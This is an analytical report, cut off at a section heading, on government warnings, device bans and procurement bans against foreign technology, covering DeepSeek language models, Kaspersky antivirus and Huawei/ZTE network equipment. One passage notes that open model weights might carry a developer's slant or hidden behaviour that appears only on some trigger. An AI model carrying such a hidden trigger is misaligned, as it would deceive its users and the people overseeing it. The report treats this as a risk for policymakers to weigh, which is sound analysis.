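# Public Advisories and Procurement Bans as Responses to Foreign AI Model Risk

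## Warnings, device bans and purchasing bans: what each does and how its effect is measured

Governments sometimes judge that a foreign technology product is a security risk, usually because its maker has to obey a state they distrust. They can warn people about the product, ban it from official devices, refuse to buy it, or ban its sale nationwide. The United States has used such measures against Russian antivirus software, Chinese network equipment and TikTok. Since early 2025, it and other governments have applied them to Chinese AI language models, especially those of DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou.

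The question of whether these measures work became more pressing in 2026. In October the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek products and stop buying them, according to Reuters' *U.S. banning Chinese AI DeepSeek from government agency IT systems* (2026). Yonhap's *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026) noted that private companies and individuals could still use the same models. A Treasury official barred from using DeepSeek at work could therefore still have a personal email assistant that runs on it. Many Americans were adopting Chinese models because they were cheap. In *Cheaper, open and intelligent*, Chan and O'Brien (2026) expected the appeal to last, at least among independent developers, unless Washington imposed an outright ban.

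### Four measures

A public advisory is an official warning about a product that leaves the decision to the user. There is nothing to enforce, so it can only work by persuading people. The issuing agency risks little except some credibility if the warning turns out to be mistaken. The product's maker may lose customers before anyone has proved the warning right.

A device ban forbids people to install or use an app or service on government-owned devices or networks. Under the federal ban on TikTok, for example, the White House budget director gave agencies 30 days to find the app on their equipment, remove it and block traffic to it (Young, 2023, *“No TikTok on Government Devices” Implementation Guidance*). Agencies could make exceptions for law enforcement, national security and security research, but only for particular programmes, with written reasons, and for a year at most. A companion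 procurement rule, *4.2202 Prohibition*, extended the ban to equipment that contractors' employees supplied for contract work, but neither rule stopped officials from using TikTok on their own phones at home.

Some states restricted use on their networks as well as on devices. Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025) described one state order that barred anyone from using DeepSeek over state-run wireless networks. As worded, the order applies even to a visitor waiting in a public office. Device bans are also easy to undo. Vought (2026), a later budget director, ended the federal TikTok ban with a three-sentence memo, *Rescission of M-23-13*.

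A procurement exclusion bars a government, and often its contractors, from buying or supplying a named product. It covers only future purchases, so copies already in use stay in place unless the government also issues a removal order, a binding instruction to take the product out of existing systems. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), now part of Title 41 of the U.S. Code, provides separately for "exclusion orders" on purchases and "removal orders" on information systems, and it requires officials to review both at least once a year. It does not authorise an order based solely on a supplier's foreign ownership. The council that recommends orders must also explain which less intrusive measures it considered and why it rejected them.

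An exclusion can also affect private companies. Under the implementing regulation, reproduced by FindLaw, both kinds of order may affect non-federal entities. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) advised that contractors whose contracts include the relevant clause must watch for new orders themselves. Each supplier then has to find out what its own products contain. In 2018, Congress barred agencies from contracting with firms that used equipment from the Chinese makers Huawei and ZTE. In *Cybersecurity Risk From Kaspersky to TikTok*, Sutherland and Dempsey (2025) interpreted the ultimate aim as getting private telecom companies to stop using the equipment too.

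A market-wide ban prohibits anyone from selling or distributing a product in the country, to private as well as public users. The US Commerce Department imposed one on the Russian antivirus maker Kaspersky. Such a ban can be politically difficult to sustain when the product is popular. Congress passed a law to force TikTok's Chinese parent to sell the app, the Supreme Court let the law stand, and the president then told the Justice Department not to enforce it. Gertz and Sherman (2025) also consider economic costs in *Beyond Bans*, arguing that a full ban on Chinese drones was impractical because Chinese companies held about 75 percent of the American consumer drone market. They accept bans where the risk is high, other remedies are weak and the side effects are small, as they judge to be the case with Huawei's network equipment.

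| Measure | Whom it binds | Who enforces it | Where the cost falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public advisory | Nobody | Nobody | Mostly on the maker, through lost sales |
| Device ban | Users of government devices and networks | Each agency's technical staff | On officials who lose a tool, and on the staff who police it |
| Procurement exclusion, with or without a removal order | Agencies and often their contractors | Purchasing officials, through contracts | On suppliers who must trace components, and on agencies that pay for replacements |
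| Market-wide ban | Anyone who sells or distributes the product | A national regulator, backed by the courts | On private users and firms, and on the regulator's time |

### What can go wrong with a foreign product

Officials most often cite the risk that data will reach a foreign state. DeepSeek's servers are in China, where government intelligence operations have broad legal authority to access private companies' infrastructure (Woollacott, 2026, *US bans DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies*). This can matter even if users share no secret documents. DHS argued that what people type, combined with public data, "could produce actionable intelligence" about Americans or government programmes.

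Hostile code is a separate danger. A maker, or a state that pressures it, can hide a harmful function in the product or add one later through an update. Antivirus software is an extreme case because it needs privileged access to the whole computer to work, and it stays in contact with its maker to fetch updates and compare findings. Network equipment has a similar weakness. Gertz and Sherman note that a single software update could bring malicious code into a mobile network well after inspectors had approved the equipment.

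Content is also a risk, even if no data leaves the country. A video app can promote some subjects and demote others, and a language model can decline a question or give a government's preferred answer in a neutral tone.

Dependence on a supplier is the least dramatic of the risks and the least specific to China. A supplier, or its government, may cut off access, raise prices or change the terms once customers have built on the product. Customers outside the US face the same risk with American suppliers. According to *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (Nolan, 2026), the US government briefly suspended foreign access to Fable 5, a leading model from the American company Anthropic.

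### Why a language model is a different kind of product

Removing an antivirus program also removes its privileges and its link to the maker, because they come as one package. A telecom switch or radio mast is a physical object that someone can find and remove. A language model, however, reaches users in two different forms, and each carries different risks.

In a hosted service, the user reaches the model through an app, website or programming interface, and the user's text goes to the operator's servers. All four risks are present. The operator sees the text, can change the model at any time, and can close the account.

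The developer of an open-weight model publishes the model's trained numerical values, called weights, so that anyone can download it, alter it and run it on their own machines. Text typed into such a copy goes to whoever runs the machine, who may not be the developer. NPR's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* (2026) found that many American firms rent Chinese models from American hosting companies for this reason. DHS drew the same distinction in its notice, tying its concern about account data to "DeepSeek-hosted instances of their models."

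Running a local copy leaves other risks in place. The weights keep any slant the developer trained into them and might also hide behaviour that appears only on some trigger. The download can also include malicious program code, and DHS gave possible malware in the models as a further reason for its order. A local copy reduces dependence on the developer, since nobody can recall a file that a company has already saved, but does not end it. Nolan relays a report that Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the open-weight model Kimi K3, was seeking up to 30 percent of what the big American cloud companies would earn from K3 services, and a developer can always keep its next model closed.

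The measures do not cover these two forms equally well. An agency can block a hosted service's address in an afternoon, but the block does not affect a copy of the same model running on an American server, under another name, inside a product the agency bought for some other purpose.

### Four yardsticks

Compliance is the share of the people or systems under a measure that have given the product up. Official figures tend to be self-reported by agencies. Under the TikTok guidance, each agency's chief information officer signed a notice that the work was complete, and the agency reported how many exceptions it had granted. Network traffic records would be stronger evidence, and a July 2026 DHS memo told agencies to monitor traffic because of DeepSeek. But these records can reveal only connections to servers already linked to the company. Udinmwen (2026), in *DHS orders federal agencies to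 eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*, predicted that tracking products that suppliers have built on DeepSeek's models would be a serious problem. It would require reliable provenance records showing which base model each product was built on and who trained that model.

Spillover is a change in behaviour among people or firms that the measure does not bind, as when a bank copies the government's list of banned apps. Displacement is the movement of users from the restricted product to another, which may carry the same risk. Similarly, Gertz and Sherman note that a ban may push the adversary towards other ways of siphoning off data. The most important outcome is a reduction in the risk itself, which is also the hardest to measure.

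A device ban can achieve full compliance and still barely reduce national use, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 50 million people in a country use AI at work, 2 million of them in government, and 10 percent of each group use a foreign model called X. X then has 5 million users, of whom 200,000 are officials. If the government bans X on its devices and every official complies, national use falls by 4 percent, to 4.8 million. If X then becomes cheaper and private use grows by a tenth, it has 5.28 million users, more than before the ban. Spillover to private users could matter more than the ban's direct effect. If the ban worried just one private user in twenty enough to stop using X, 240,000 people would stop, more than the number of officials who did.

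If 60,000 of the officials switch to another foreign service that sends text to the same country, the number of exposed officials has fallen by only 70 percent, even though every official still complies with the ban on X.

A head count can also make a ban look weaker than it is. If an official's text is worth twenty times as much to a foreign intelligence service as a private user's, total exposure before the ban is 200,000 × 20 + 4.8 million, or 8.8 million units. With full compliance and no displacement, it drops to 4.8 million, a fall of 45 percent, even though national use barely changes. With the 60,000 switchers, it drops to 6 million, a fall of 32 percent. A government that wants only to protect its own files could reasonably call either result a success, but one that worries about what the whole population reads could not.

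The unit of measurement also matters. *美国企业开源AI支出89%流向中国模型，调用量连续28周超美国* (2026), from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), reported that Chinese models handled 55 percent of the text passing through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, in one week of November 2026. It also reported a survey in which open models took 4 percent of American companies' spending on models and Chinese ones took 89 percent of that, so Chinese open models received about 3.6 percent of the total. The two figures cover different groups of customers, and cheap models always have a larger share of volume than of spending.

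### The missing comparison group

To say that a measure changed behaviour, one has to know what people would have done without it. This is usually hard because a national order applies to all the agencies it covers at once, leaving no similar group for comparison. Orders also tend to coincide with other events that affect behaviour. Warnings about Russian software multiplied after Russia invaded Ukraine, when many customers had their own reasons to stop using it. With Chinese models, the main complication is low prices, which encourage use. Quartz (2026) quoted an OpenRouter analyst who put the price of open Chinese models at 60 to 90 percent below that of leading American ones. Savings that large could increase use even if a warning reduced it, so a rise in use would not show that the warning had no effect.

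Researchers can sometimes compare places that acted with places that did not. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the share of firms using a model rises from 10 to 13 percent in a state that banned it on official devices, and from 10 to 15 percent in a neighbouring state that did nothing. The comparison suggests that the ban held use down by two percentage points, an effect that the first state's figures alone would not show. This assumes that use would otherwise have risen equally in both states, which is doubtful, since states that ban a product may have been warier of it from the start. The comparison also understates the ban's effect if firms in the second state read the same news and held back too, and the understatement grows as the ban's influence spreads.

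The Commerce Department, the Navy, New York, Tennessee and Virginia had barred DeepSeek from their devices before the DHS order, so a count that began in October 2026 would miss any effect of those earlier rules.

A lack of known incidents is weak evidence that a product is safe. Spies try to leave no trace, and malicious code planted for later use does nothing visible until someone activates it. Gertz and Sherman report that experts consider it nearly impossible for outsiders to find code hidden among the millions of lines in an app like TikTok, especially at the rate the app changes. If a product had caused five breaches and investigators had a one-in-ten chance of discovering each, they would find none about 59 percent of the time (0.9^5). A clean record after a ban is equally weak evidence that the ban worked, because the record may have been clean before it.

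American courts have not required the government to show a past security incident before it excludes a product. According to Sutherland and Dempsey, when Kaspersky challenged its exclusion from federal systems, the appeals court relied on a "not insignificant probability" of compromise and on how much damage a breach could do. That is a sensible standard for a buyer deciding what to install. It also lets a government act without counting past harm, and so without a baseline for judging the measure afterwards. Researchers then have to measure exposure instead, such as the number of machines that still run the product or the amount of official text that still reaches a foreign server.

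## Kaspersky antivirus: from a US federal removal order to a national sales ban

Kaspersky, a cybersecurity company based in Moscow, had about 400 million users worldwide in 2017. Over the next eight years, US agencies stopped buying its antivirus software and then had to remove it, Germany warned the public about it, the US Commerce Department banned its sale, and Australia removed it from government systems. The measures overlapped, so their effects are hard to separate, but no other product allows as direct a comparison between a warning and a ban.

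### Why antivirus software is a special risk

An antivirus program has privileged access to the whole computer and a constant link to its maker. It downloads updates over this link and sometimes uploads copies of suspicious files for the maker's analysts to examine. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) pointed out in *Virenschutzsoftware des Herstellers Kaspersky* (2022) that the connection is encrypted and nobody can check it. A customer cannot easily tell whether the program has uploaded a virus sample or a confidential memo.

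A detection rule is a pattern that antivirus software searches for. A rule that finds a known virus differs little from one that finds the code name of a secret programme, and the software's maker can deliver either in a routine update.

Kaspersky's software could pose this risk even if the company were honest. An expert told Congress in 2017 that Russian surveillance law could give the state access to federal computers through Kaspersky without the company's "willful complicity", according to the appeals court opinion in *Kaspersky Lab, Inc. v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (Tatel, 2018). The BSI later warned that a Russian maker could attack its customers by choice or under compulsion, or that hackers could spy on the maker and turn its software against its customers without its knowledge. The maker's good intentions and clean record would protect customers only against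 an attack by choice.

### The 2017 removal order

The first American measure was a procurement exclusion. On 11 July 2017 the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, took Kaspersky off its list of approved vendors (Center for Internet Security, *Cyber Alert*, 2017). Copies already installed kept running until DHS ordered their removal on 13 September in Binding Operational Directive 17-01.

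CISA, the DHS agency that oversees the security of federal civilian systems, hosts the text of *BOD 17-01* on its website. The directive gave agencies 30 days to search their systems and report which Kaspersky products they had found, on how many machines and by what method. By day 60, they had to give DHS a removal plan that covered costs, replacements and any security functions they would lose in the meantime. They had to start carrying out the plan on day 90 and then report every 30 days until they had finished, though DHS set no deadline for finishing.

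The order did not cover national security systems or certain military and intelligence systems. It also left out Kaspersky code inside other companies' products, which is harder to find than Kaspersky-branded software.

Two months later Jeanette Manfra, the DHS official in charge, gave Congress the first results. According to the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *A Survey of Compliance with the DHS Directive* (2018), 96 of 102 agencies had reported, and about 15 percent of those, or roughly 14 agencies, had found Kaspersky on their systems. The six that had not reported were very small, some with only six to ten staff, and lacked the tools to search.

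Most of the agencies that had the software seem not to have chosen it. Manfra said it had usually come bundled with new computers. NASA had found a few such machines between 2013 and August 2017, and its procurement office had no record of buying the product separately. Good substitutes were also already in place. NASA had used the American product Symantec as its standard since 2010, and the Defense Department had licences for Symantec and McAfee. Since few agencies depended on the software and replacing it was easy, the directive was a fairly undemanding test of a removal order.

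Even so, compliance was hard to prove. DHS could compare agencies' reports with its own network monitoring, and Manfra said it had never needed to punish an agency over any of the six directives it had issued by then. But Representative Clay Higgins cited a security expert who had warned that uninstalling the program might leave parts of it behind and recommended replacing the hard drive. NASA's chief information officer replied that cybersecurity was "never a 100 percent deal". In 2019, Brewster's *Kaspersky Software Lingers On Sensitive Government Systems 2 Years After U.S. Ban* reported that the software was still on government networks, including military ones. Its source was a former CIA analyst whose company had been looking for the software.

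### The hearing Kaspersky got, and the lawsuit it lost

This was the first time DHS had used such a directive against a named company. According to Sutherland and Dempsey, DHS lawyers chose to give Kaspersky notice and a chance to respond, although the law did not require it. They also decided not to use classified information, because they would have had to show it to the company or ask a court to rely on secret evidence. Kaspersky's lawyers received the same binder of several hundred pages that the acting secretary had read. The company responded with a large package of documents and an oral presentation. The acting secretary reviewed both and made the order final in December.

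Congress had meanwhile written a broader ban into that year's defence act. From 1 October 2018, Section 1634 barred every federal body from using any hardware, software or services that Kaspersky had developed "in whole or in part". This formally closed much of the gap for embedded code, and it meant DHS could no longer end the ban by reversing its own order.

Kaspersky challenged both measures. It argued that the statute was a bill of attainder, a law that punishes a named party without trial, which the Constitution forbids. The court asked whether the burden on the company was so far out of proportion to the security purpose that only a wish to punish could explain it. Tatel concluded that it was not, because the government had stopped only its own use of the software and everyone else could still buy it.

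Kaspersky had suggested less severe options, such as an expiry date, a ban that would lift if the company left Russia, or the ordinary procedure for excluding a contractor from future business. Judge Tatel replied that the ordinary procedure would have lost Kaspersky the same government sales while leaving the installed copies in place. The courts never ruled on the merits of the directive. Kaspersky had no standing to challenge it because the statute covered more products and more agencies, so striking down the directive alone would not have helped the company.

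In response to the Kaspersky case, Congress also passed the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) in 2018 to give officials a standing procedure for similar cases.

### Customers the federal rules did not bind

Tatel was legally correct that private buyers remained free to buy Kaspersky software, but many were already turning away from it. The FBI briefed American companies on its concerns during 2017. The electronics chain Best Buy stopped selling the software in early September, days before the DHS directive, and Office Depot followed soon after. In its complaint against the statute, Kaspersky Lab said that the law inflicted "profound reputational injury by design".

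According to Kaspersky's own unaudited figures, its North American sales fell by 8 percent in 2017 and 25 percent in 2018, a total drop of about 31 percent. Its worldwide revenue rose by 8 percent and then 4 percent in the same two years, reaching $726 million.

The contrast with the rest of the world makes it unlikely that the product had simply become less attractive, but it does not show that the directive caused the whole drop. The FBI's briefings served as private advisories, newspapers were reporting that secrets had been stolen through the software, and some shoppers may have skipped it only because Best Buy no longer stocked it. Still, federal agencies could hardly account for a drop that large, since only about 14 of them had the software, mostly as bundled copies. Most of the drop must have come from people and firms that were not bound by any rule.

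### Germany's public warning

On 15 March 2022, less than three weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, Germany's BSI rated the risk from Kaspersky's antivirus software as "high" and recommended replacing it. This was the agency's first public warning about a manufacturer's complete product segment, according to heise online's *Kaspersky*, and was still the only one in early 2026.

The BSI considered operators of critical infrastructure, and companies and public authorities with special security needs, to be most at risk. Consumers were probably of least interest to an attacker, though they could suffer collateral damage. Germany had no ban on the software in public administration, so public bodies could keep using it, and the BSI asked all users to assess their own situation. It also worried that people would overreact. Its motto for businesses was "Ablösen statt Abschalten" (replace rather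 than switch off), because a company that removed its protection without a substitute would be exposed to ordinary criminals.

The BSI based its warning on Section 7 of the law governing the agency, which lets it warn the public about security gaps in products. Such a gap is usually a flaw in the code that the maker can fix, but the BSI objected to Kaspersky's exposure to the Russian state, which no software update could remove. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2022) found it unclear exactly which power the agency had used, and noted that it had acted without proof of a concrete threat from the products.

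On 21 March, Kaspersky's German subsidiary asked for an urgent order against the warning. The administrative court in Cologne refused on 1 April, and the higher court in Münster dismissed the appeal on 28 April, according to BornCity's *OLG court ruling*. The Münster judges regarded antivirus software as an exposed target for offensive operations in cyberspace and held the warning lawful, according to B2B Cyber Security's *Kaspersky vs. BSI*. The Federal Constitutional Court then declined to hear a complaint because Kaspersky had not yet taken the main case through the ordinary courts (Bundesverfassungsgericht (2022)). In these fast-track proceedings, the courts let the warning stand after a summary review, without a full trial of the evidence.

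Tech Newsday's *Germany Warn Users Not To Use Russian Anti-virus Software* reported Kaspersky's complaint that the BSI had decided "on political grounds" and without a technical assessment of its products. This criticism has some merit. The BSI pointed to no malicious code, and the war was the new circumstance in the weeks before the warning. But the program's deep access is a technical fact, and judging whether Moscow might exploit it during a war has to be partly political. The charge would be more serious if the agency had kept the warning in place for reasons unrelated to security.

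In letters from January 2026 (*Kaspersky-Warnung*), Michels, Kaspersky's head of European public affairs, wrote that a new version of the law requires the BSI to take down a warning after six months unless there are still sufficient signs of danger. He quoted the minutes of a BSI leadership meeting on 8 December 2025, which Kaspersky had obtained through a freedom of information request. At the meeting, one department head argued for keeping the warning about Kaspersky because the facts had not changed and withdrawing it would raise doubts for no reason. According to Michels, the department responsible for the warning had proposed removing it.

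Michels is an interested party and chose which lines to quote. Even so, fear of looking inconsistent is a poor reason for an official warning. The argument that the facts had not changed is better, since the war continued and the company was still exposed to Russian pressure. That argument also means that nothing Kaspersky does to its software can end the warning. The company has been lobbying for a narrower law. Its entry in the German parliament's Lobbyregister, *Konkretisierung der Rolle des BSI sowie der Warnbefugnis des BSI* (2026), proposes limiting such warnings to flaws that a patch can fix, which would have prevented the BSI from issuing this one.

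### Did German users listen?

There is no good count of German users before and after March 2022, so the effect of the warning on its own is uncertain. Michels put the combined damage to Kaspersky and its business partners in the high hundreds of millions and mentioned companies that had switched because of the warning. A firm threatening to sue for damages has a reason to give a large number, but Kaspersky would be unlikely to spend four years fighting a warning that had done it no financial harm.

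Other evidence suggests that many users stayed. B2B Cyber Security reported that in the summer of 2022 the BSI's president called it negligent to use the software in critical infrastructure or state parliaments, which suggests that some of them still used it. Two years later, Germany and Italy still had the largest groups of Kaspersky users that the American firm Bitsight could see in Europe. A substantial number of users therefore kept the software despite a well-publicised official warning that was issued during a war and upheld in court. The warning may still have had an effect, since Germany is a big country and may have started with many users.

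Michels also claimed that the warning had weakened German security, because several organisations that stopped using Kaspersky later suffered ransomware attacks, but he named none of them. Ransomware hits customers of every antivirus maker, so the claim means little without the attack rate among those that kept using Kaspersky.

### The 2024 American sales ban

In June 2024 the US Commerce Department went much further than Germany and banned Kaspersky's cybersecurity and antivirus products from the whole American market. Mayer Brown (2024) noted that this was the department's first product ban under its powers over foreign technology. The ban took effect in two steps, according to Crowell & Moring's *Growing Technology Supply Chain Risks*. From 20 July Kaspersky could not make new agreements with Americans, including those living abroad. After 29 September it could no longer send them software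 or updates.

According to Fortune (2024), Commerce said the risk depended on whether Kaspersky's products could "be used strategically to cause harm to the United States". It did not claim that the software was bad at catching viruses. The German government stayed with its warning about the company. According to heise online's *BSI*, it was not considering a sales ban.

The US ban applied to the seller and did not prohibit people from using the software. According to the law firm Nixon Peabody's *BIS’s OICTS issues first Final Determination prohibiting Russian Kaspersky software* (2024), people who kept using it faced no civil or criminal penalty. However, they would lose the virus signature updates that antivirus software needs, so the product would get worse every week. The Commerce Department recommended that they find another vendor. For existing users, the ban was therefore an advisory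 with a strong incentive to follow it.

In response to the September deadline, Kaspersky replaced its software on American customers' computers with a different antivirus program, UltraAV, without warning them. The company said it wanted to keep them protected, and a gap in protection was a real danger. But people in national security questioned whether the switch was proper and what it implied about the access Kaspersky had held.

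Commerce considered Kaspersky a threat because it could push unwanted software onto American machines, and Kaspersky demonstrated that ability by installing UltraAV on the machines of customers who hadn't requested it. Nothing suggests that UltraAV was malicious, and the customers who ended up with it did leave Kaspersky. But Kaspersky had chosen the replacement, so many users went from one program with deep system access to another without making a decision.

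### Who was still running it

The best public measurements of the ban come from Bitsight, which sells companies information about their own and their suppliers' security weaknesses. Its researchers identified organisations whose internet addresses connected to Kaspersky's update servers. In July 2024, Umbelino and Olcott, in *The Impact of the Kaspersky Ban*, counted 2,540 American organisations making such connections, including 230 members of the Fortune 1000, a list of the largest US companies. Several federal agencies were still connecting almost seven years after the DHS directive.

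By 30 November, two months after updates became illegal, 58 percent of the American organisations seen using Kaspersky earlier in the year had apparently stopped, according to Umbelino and Olcott's *The Aftermath of the Kaspersky Ban*. The other 42 percent, more than 1,000 organisations, were still using it. They included 19 government agencies, but the paper does not report how many of these were federal.

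| Bitsight's counts | April 2024 | 30 November 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisations worldwide | nearly 22,000 | about 8,000 | −64% |
| Internet addresses worldwide | over 7 million | about 2 million | −71% |
| US organisations | not given | over 1,000 | −58% |
| German organisations | not given | not given | −69% |

Surprisingly, the last two rows show that use fell faster in Germany, which had only a warning, than in the United States, which had a ban. Umbelino and Olcott also found larger declines in Britain and Italy, which restricted the software only in government, than in the United States.

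The figures do not show that warnings work better than bans. The German warning was already two years old in April 2024, and everyone still using Kaspersky then had ignored it or missed it. Something new must have made them leave, and the American ban is the obvious candidate. Multinational companies may have removed the software everywhere at once, and European customers may have doubted the future of a supplier that had just lost the American market. If so, the German decline is a side effect of the American ban. Alternatively, Kaspersky may have changed how it delivered updates, which would make its users harder to detect even if none of them left.

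The counts have other weaknesses. An organisation may connect to an update server without using the product, since security researchers and intelligence services also contact these servers to study them. That could explain some of the 19 government agencies. Bitsight thought, however, that its method probably underestimated the total number of users, and its organisation counts excluded home users. An American machine that contacted the server in November may have requested an update and received nothing, in which case the old program was still installed but no longer maintained.

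Bitsight also has a commercial interest in reporting many leftover installations, since both articles end by offering customers help in finding Kaspersky on their own and their suppliers' systems. But it published its method and main limits, and its finding that 58 percent had left is hardly alarmist. The exact percentages are less reliable than the overall pattern of a large fall within months and a sizeable remainder.

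In February 2025, after these figures came out, Australia's Department of Home Affairs ordered federal government bodies to remove Kaspersky products and web services by 1 April and not to install them again. Private users could still choose to use them. The department's secretary, Stephanie Foster, said she had also considered the need to send a strong signal to critical infrastructure operators and other Australian governments, which suggests she expected the order to influence organisations it did not bind.

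### What anyone has shown about misuse

The most serious public allegation against Kaspersky dates from 2017. Mayer Brown recalled press reports that Russian hackers had exploited the company's software to take classified files from a National Security Agency contractor's computer. The chairman of the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology cited a newspaper account that the hackers had searched computers around the world for the code names of American intelligence programmes. Kaspersky denied helping any government with espionage. It said that its software had detected hacking tools on the contractor's computer in 2014 and uploaded an archive containing them, and that its founder had ordered the copy deleted once he learned what it was.

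The two accounts disagree about who took the files and why, but in both, secret material left an American home computer through the antivirus program. A removal order for federal systems would not have applied to that computer. The Defense Department had a more relevant safeguard, since its antivirus licences also covered employees' home computers.

Officials had found much less on government systems. Manfra told Congress in November 2017 that DHS had not identified any compromise so far, although it was still checking with the agencies. Kaspersky Lab emphasized this in court, and Michels still argued in 2026 that no incident anywhere had confirmed the BSI's fears. The lack of confirmed incidents proves little either way, so the public case against Kaspersky rests mainly on what the software could do and what Russian law could demand. That is enough to justify a government choosing a different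 antivirus program, which is a small burden. It is less clear that it justifies taking the choice away from every private customer, as Commerce did on the basis of a prediction.

Kaspersky has tried to answer that prediction with a transparency programme. Michels listed an outside audit of how the company developed and released its virus databases from August 2024 to July 2025. He also listed a certificate for how it transmits and stores suspicious files at data centres in Germany, Switzerland and Canada. Separately, he cited a study commissioned by the Tyrol chamber of commerce in which Kaspersky met or exceeded industry benchmarks on 57 of 60 criteria.

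These checks make some kinds of abuse harder, such as a lone employee tampering with an update. They are less useful against a secret order from the Russian state, because an audit describes how a company behaved in the past. Source code inspection has the weakness that Gertz and Sherman describe for TikTok. Events in Russia also still affect Kaspersky. WinFuture's *Probleme mit Kaspersky-Diensten nach Drohnenangriffen in Russland* (2026) reports that the company's customer portal, VPN and password manager failed worldwide in October 2026 after drone attacks there. Kaspersky said that the antivirus protection on customers' own machines kept working.

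The US ban also created a new risk for Americans who kept using the software. An antivirus program without updates misses new malware, and anyone who finds a flaw in it can exploit its deep access to the computer. WinFuture's *Neuer Exploit* (2026) reports that in September 2026 a researcher using the name Nightmare Eclipse published a working attack on Kaspersky's business software before the company had a fix. The attack gives an intruder who is already on a machine greater control over it. When Kaspersky repairs the flaw, it can send the update to German companies that disregarded the BSI's warning, but the ban prohibits it from sending the update to American companies.

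## Huawei and ZTE network equipment: early warnings and late removal

Huawei and ZTE are Chinese companies that make switches, routers and radio equipment for phone networks. In October 2012 the intelligence committee of the US House of Representatives warned American companies against buying from either of them, but some carriers bought anyway. Removing the Huawei and ZTE equipment has taken far longer than removing Kaspersky's software, because a carrier needs a working replacement, often on a remote mast, before it can switch the old equipment off. By June 2026 carriers had finished 53 of the 126 government-funded removal projects.

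### The 2012 warning

In February 2011, Huawei published an open letter that denied any security problem and invited the US government to investigate it fully. The House Intelligence Committee began investigating Huawei and ZTE that November. Its staff interviewed officials at both companies' headquarters in China, and both companies testified at an open hearing in September 2012. According to the committee, Chinese executives had never before testified to Congress.

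Rogers and Ruppersberger (2012) argued in *Investigative Report on the U.S. National Security Issues* that the main danger was suppliers' access to networks. Equipment makers often sell maintenance too, which lets their staff access a network remotely to install updates and fix faults. China could use that access to spy, or to shut a network down in a crisis. Chinese law appeared to oblige Huawei and ZTE to help, and if their managers refused, an intelligence service could recruit a technician instead.

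Much of the public report covers what the companies would not disclose, such as the role of their internal Communist Party committees. The two congressmen conceded that "this alone does not prove wrongdoing" and put further material in a classified annex that rural carriers could not read when comparing bids.

They recommended that government systems contain no Huawei or ZTE parts and that contractors on sensitive programmes exclude them too. They also "strongly encouraged" private network operators to find other suppliers, but this was a public advisory with no penalty for ignoring it.

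### Why large carriers stayed away and small ones did not

The largest American mobile carriers did not build their networks with Huawei or ZTE equipment, but the public warning may not be the reason, because officials had been pressing them in private for years. The Washington Post reported in 2010 that the National Security Agency had urged AT&T not to choose Huawei for its next mobile network. AT&T sold a great deal to the government and had reason to listen. Later that year, while Sprint was considering bids from both Chinese companies, Commerce Secretary Gary Locke called its chief executive to express concern, and Sprint chose other suppliers.

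Huawei had also tried to enter the American market through an acquisition. According to JD Supra, it tried to buy 3Leaf Systems, a technology company, in 2010 but withdrew after the government panel that reviews foreign investments objected to the deal.

Officials kept pressing companies privately after the warning. The Japanese company SoftBank needed the US government's approval to buy Sprint in 2013, and the companies agreed to remove Huawei equipment from Clearwire, a smaller network that Sprint was taking over. Officials who can block a merger have more influence than a congressional report. The report may have made the large carriers more determined to avoid Huawei and ZTE equipment, but they avoided it mostly because of the phone calls and the contracts and approvals that gave officials leverage.

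Small rural carriers had fewer federal contracts to lose and seldom needed approval for a merger. In a November 2026 report comparing Huawei's spread with that of Chinese AI models, the House Homeland Security Committee found that these carriers kept buying the equipment because it was affordable and worked. The Rural Wireless Association, a trade group, told the telecoms regulator in 2018 that about a quarter of its members had Huawei or ZTE equipment in their networks.

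Their choice made commercial sense because the warning described a danger to the whole country, while the extra cost of another supplier would have fallen on a company with few customers per mast. The federal government also helped pay for the equipment. For seven years after the warning, carriers could buy Huawei and ZTE products with money from the Universal Service Fund, a federal programme that subsidises phone service in remote areas.

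### Section 889 and the subsidy ban

Congress replaced advice with a binding rule in Section 889 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2019. Part A, in force from August 2019, bars agencies from buying products or services in which Huawei or ZTE equipment is a substantial or essential component. Part B, in force from August 2020, bars agencies from contracting with a company that uses such equipment, even if the use has nothing to do with the contract. For example, a company that makes boots for the army could lose its contract because it has a Huawei router in its office.

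Part B gave private companies a strong reason to avoid Huawei, but Section 889 made an exception for phone carriers that served the government. An agency could still buy service from a carrier whose network connected to another company's Huawei equipment, such as when an official's phone roamed onto a rural network. The exception did not cover a contractor's own use of such a service. Because the exception let large carriers keep both their federal contracts and their links to rural networks, they had less reason to press rural carriers to replace their Huawei equipment.

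Agency heads could give a contractor one waiver, for up to two years, if the contractor disclosed its covered equipment and presented a plan to remove it. The director of national intelligence could grant broader waivers. The Defense Department obtained a short one in August 2020 to keep buying low-risk goods such as food and clothing while its suppliers checked their systems.

Contractors do this checking themselves. The rule requires a "reasonable inquiry" but no audit. A contractor that discovers covered equipment while working on a contract has one business day to report it, according to PolicyRisk's *Gov Seeks Feedback on Extending Ban on Shady Telecom in Contracts* (2026). The same notice estimated the paperwork at 1,844,850 hours a year across 987,978 respondents. That is just under two hours each, or the work of about 920 full-time employees in total. The estimate does not include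 the cost of replacing equipment.

Huawei challenged the ban with the same constitutional argument that had failed for Kaspersky, and lost. Sutherland and Dempsey recount that the district judge relied largely on the Kaspersky ruling and treated the ban as a decision about information security. An executive order of May 2019 also let the Commerce Department prohibit transactions in foreign technology. The press assumed that Huawei and ZTE were the targets, but the department never applied the order to either company.

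In November 2019 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the telecoms regulator, barred rural carriers from spending Universal Service money on Huawei or ZTE equipment. This reduced the Chinese companies' price advantage but did not require carriers to remove equipment they had already installed. In 2020 Congress wrote the subsidy ban into law and told the FCC to reimburse carriers for removing the old equipment.

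### Rip and replace

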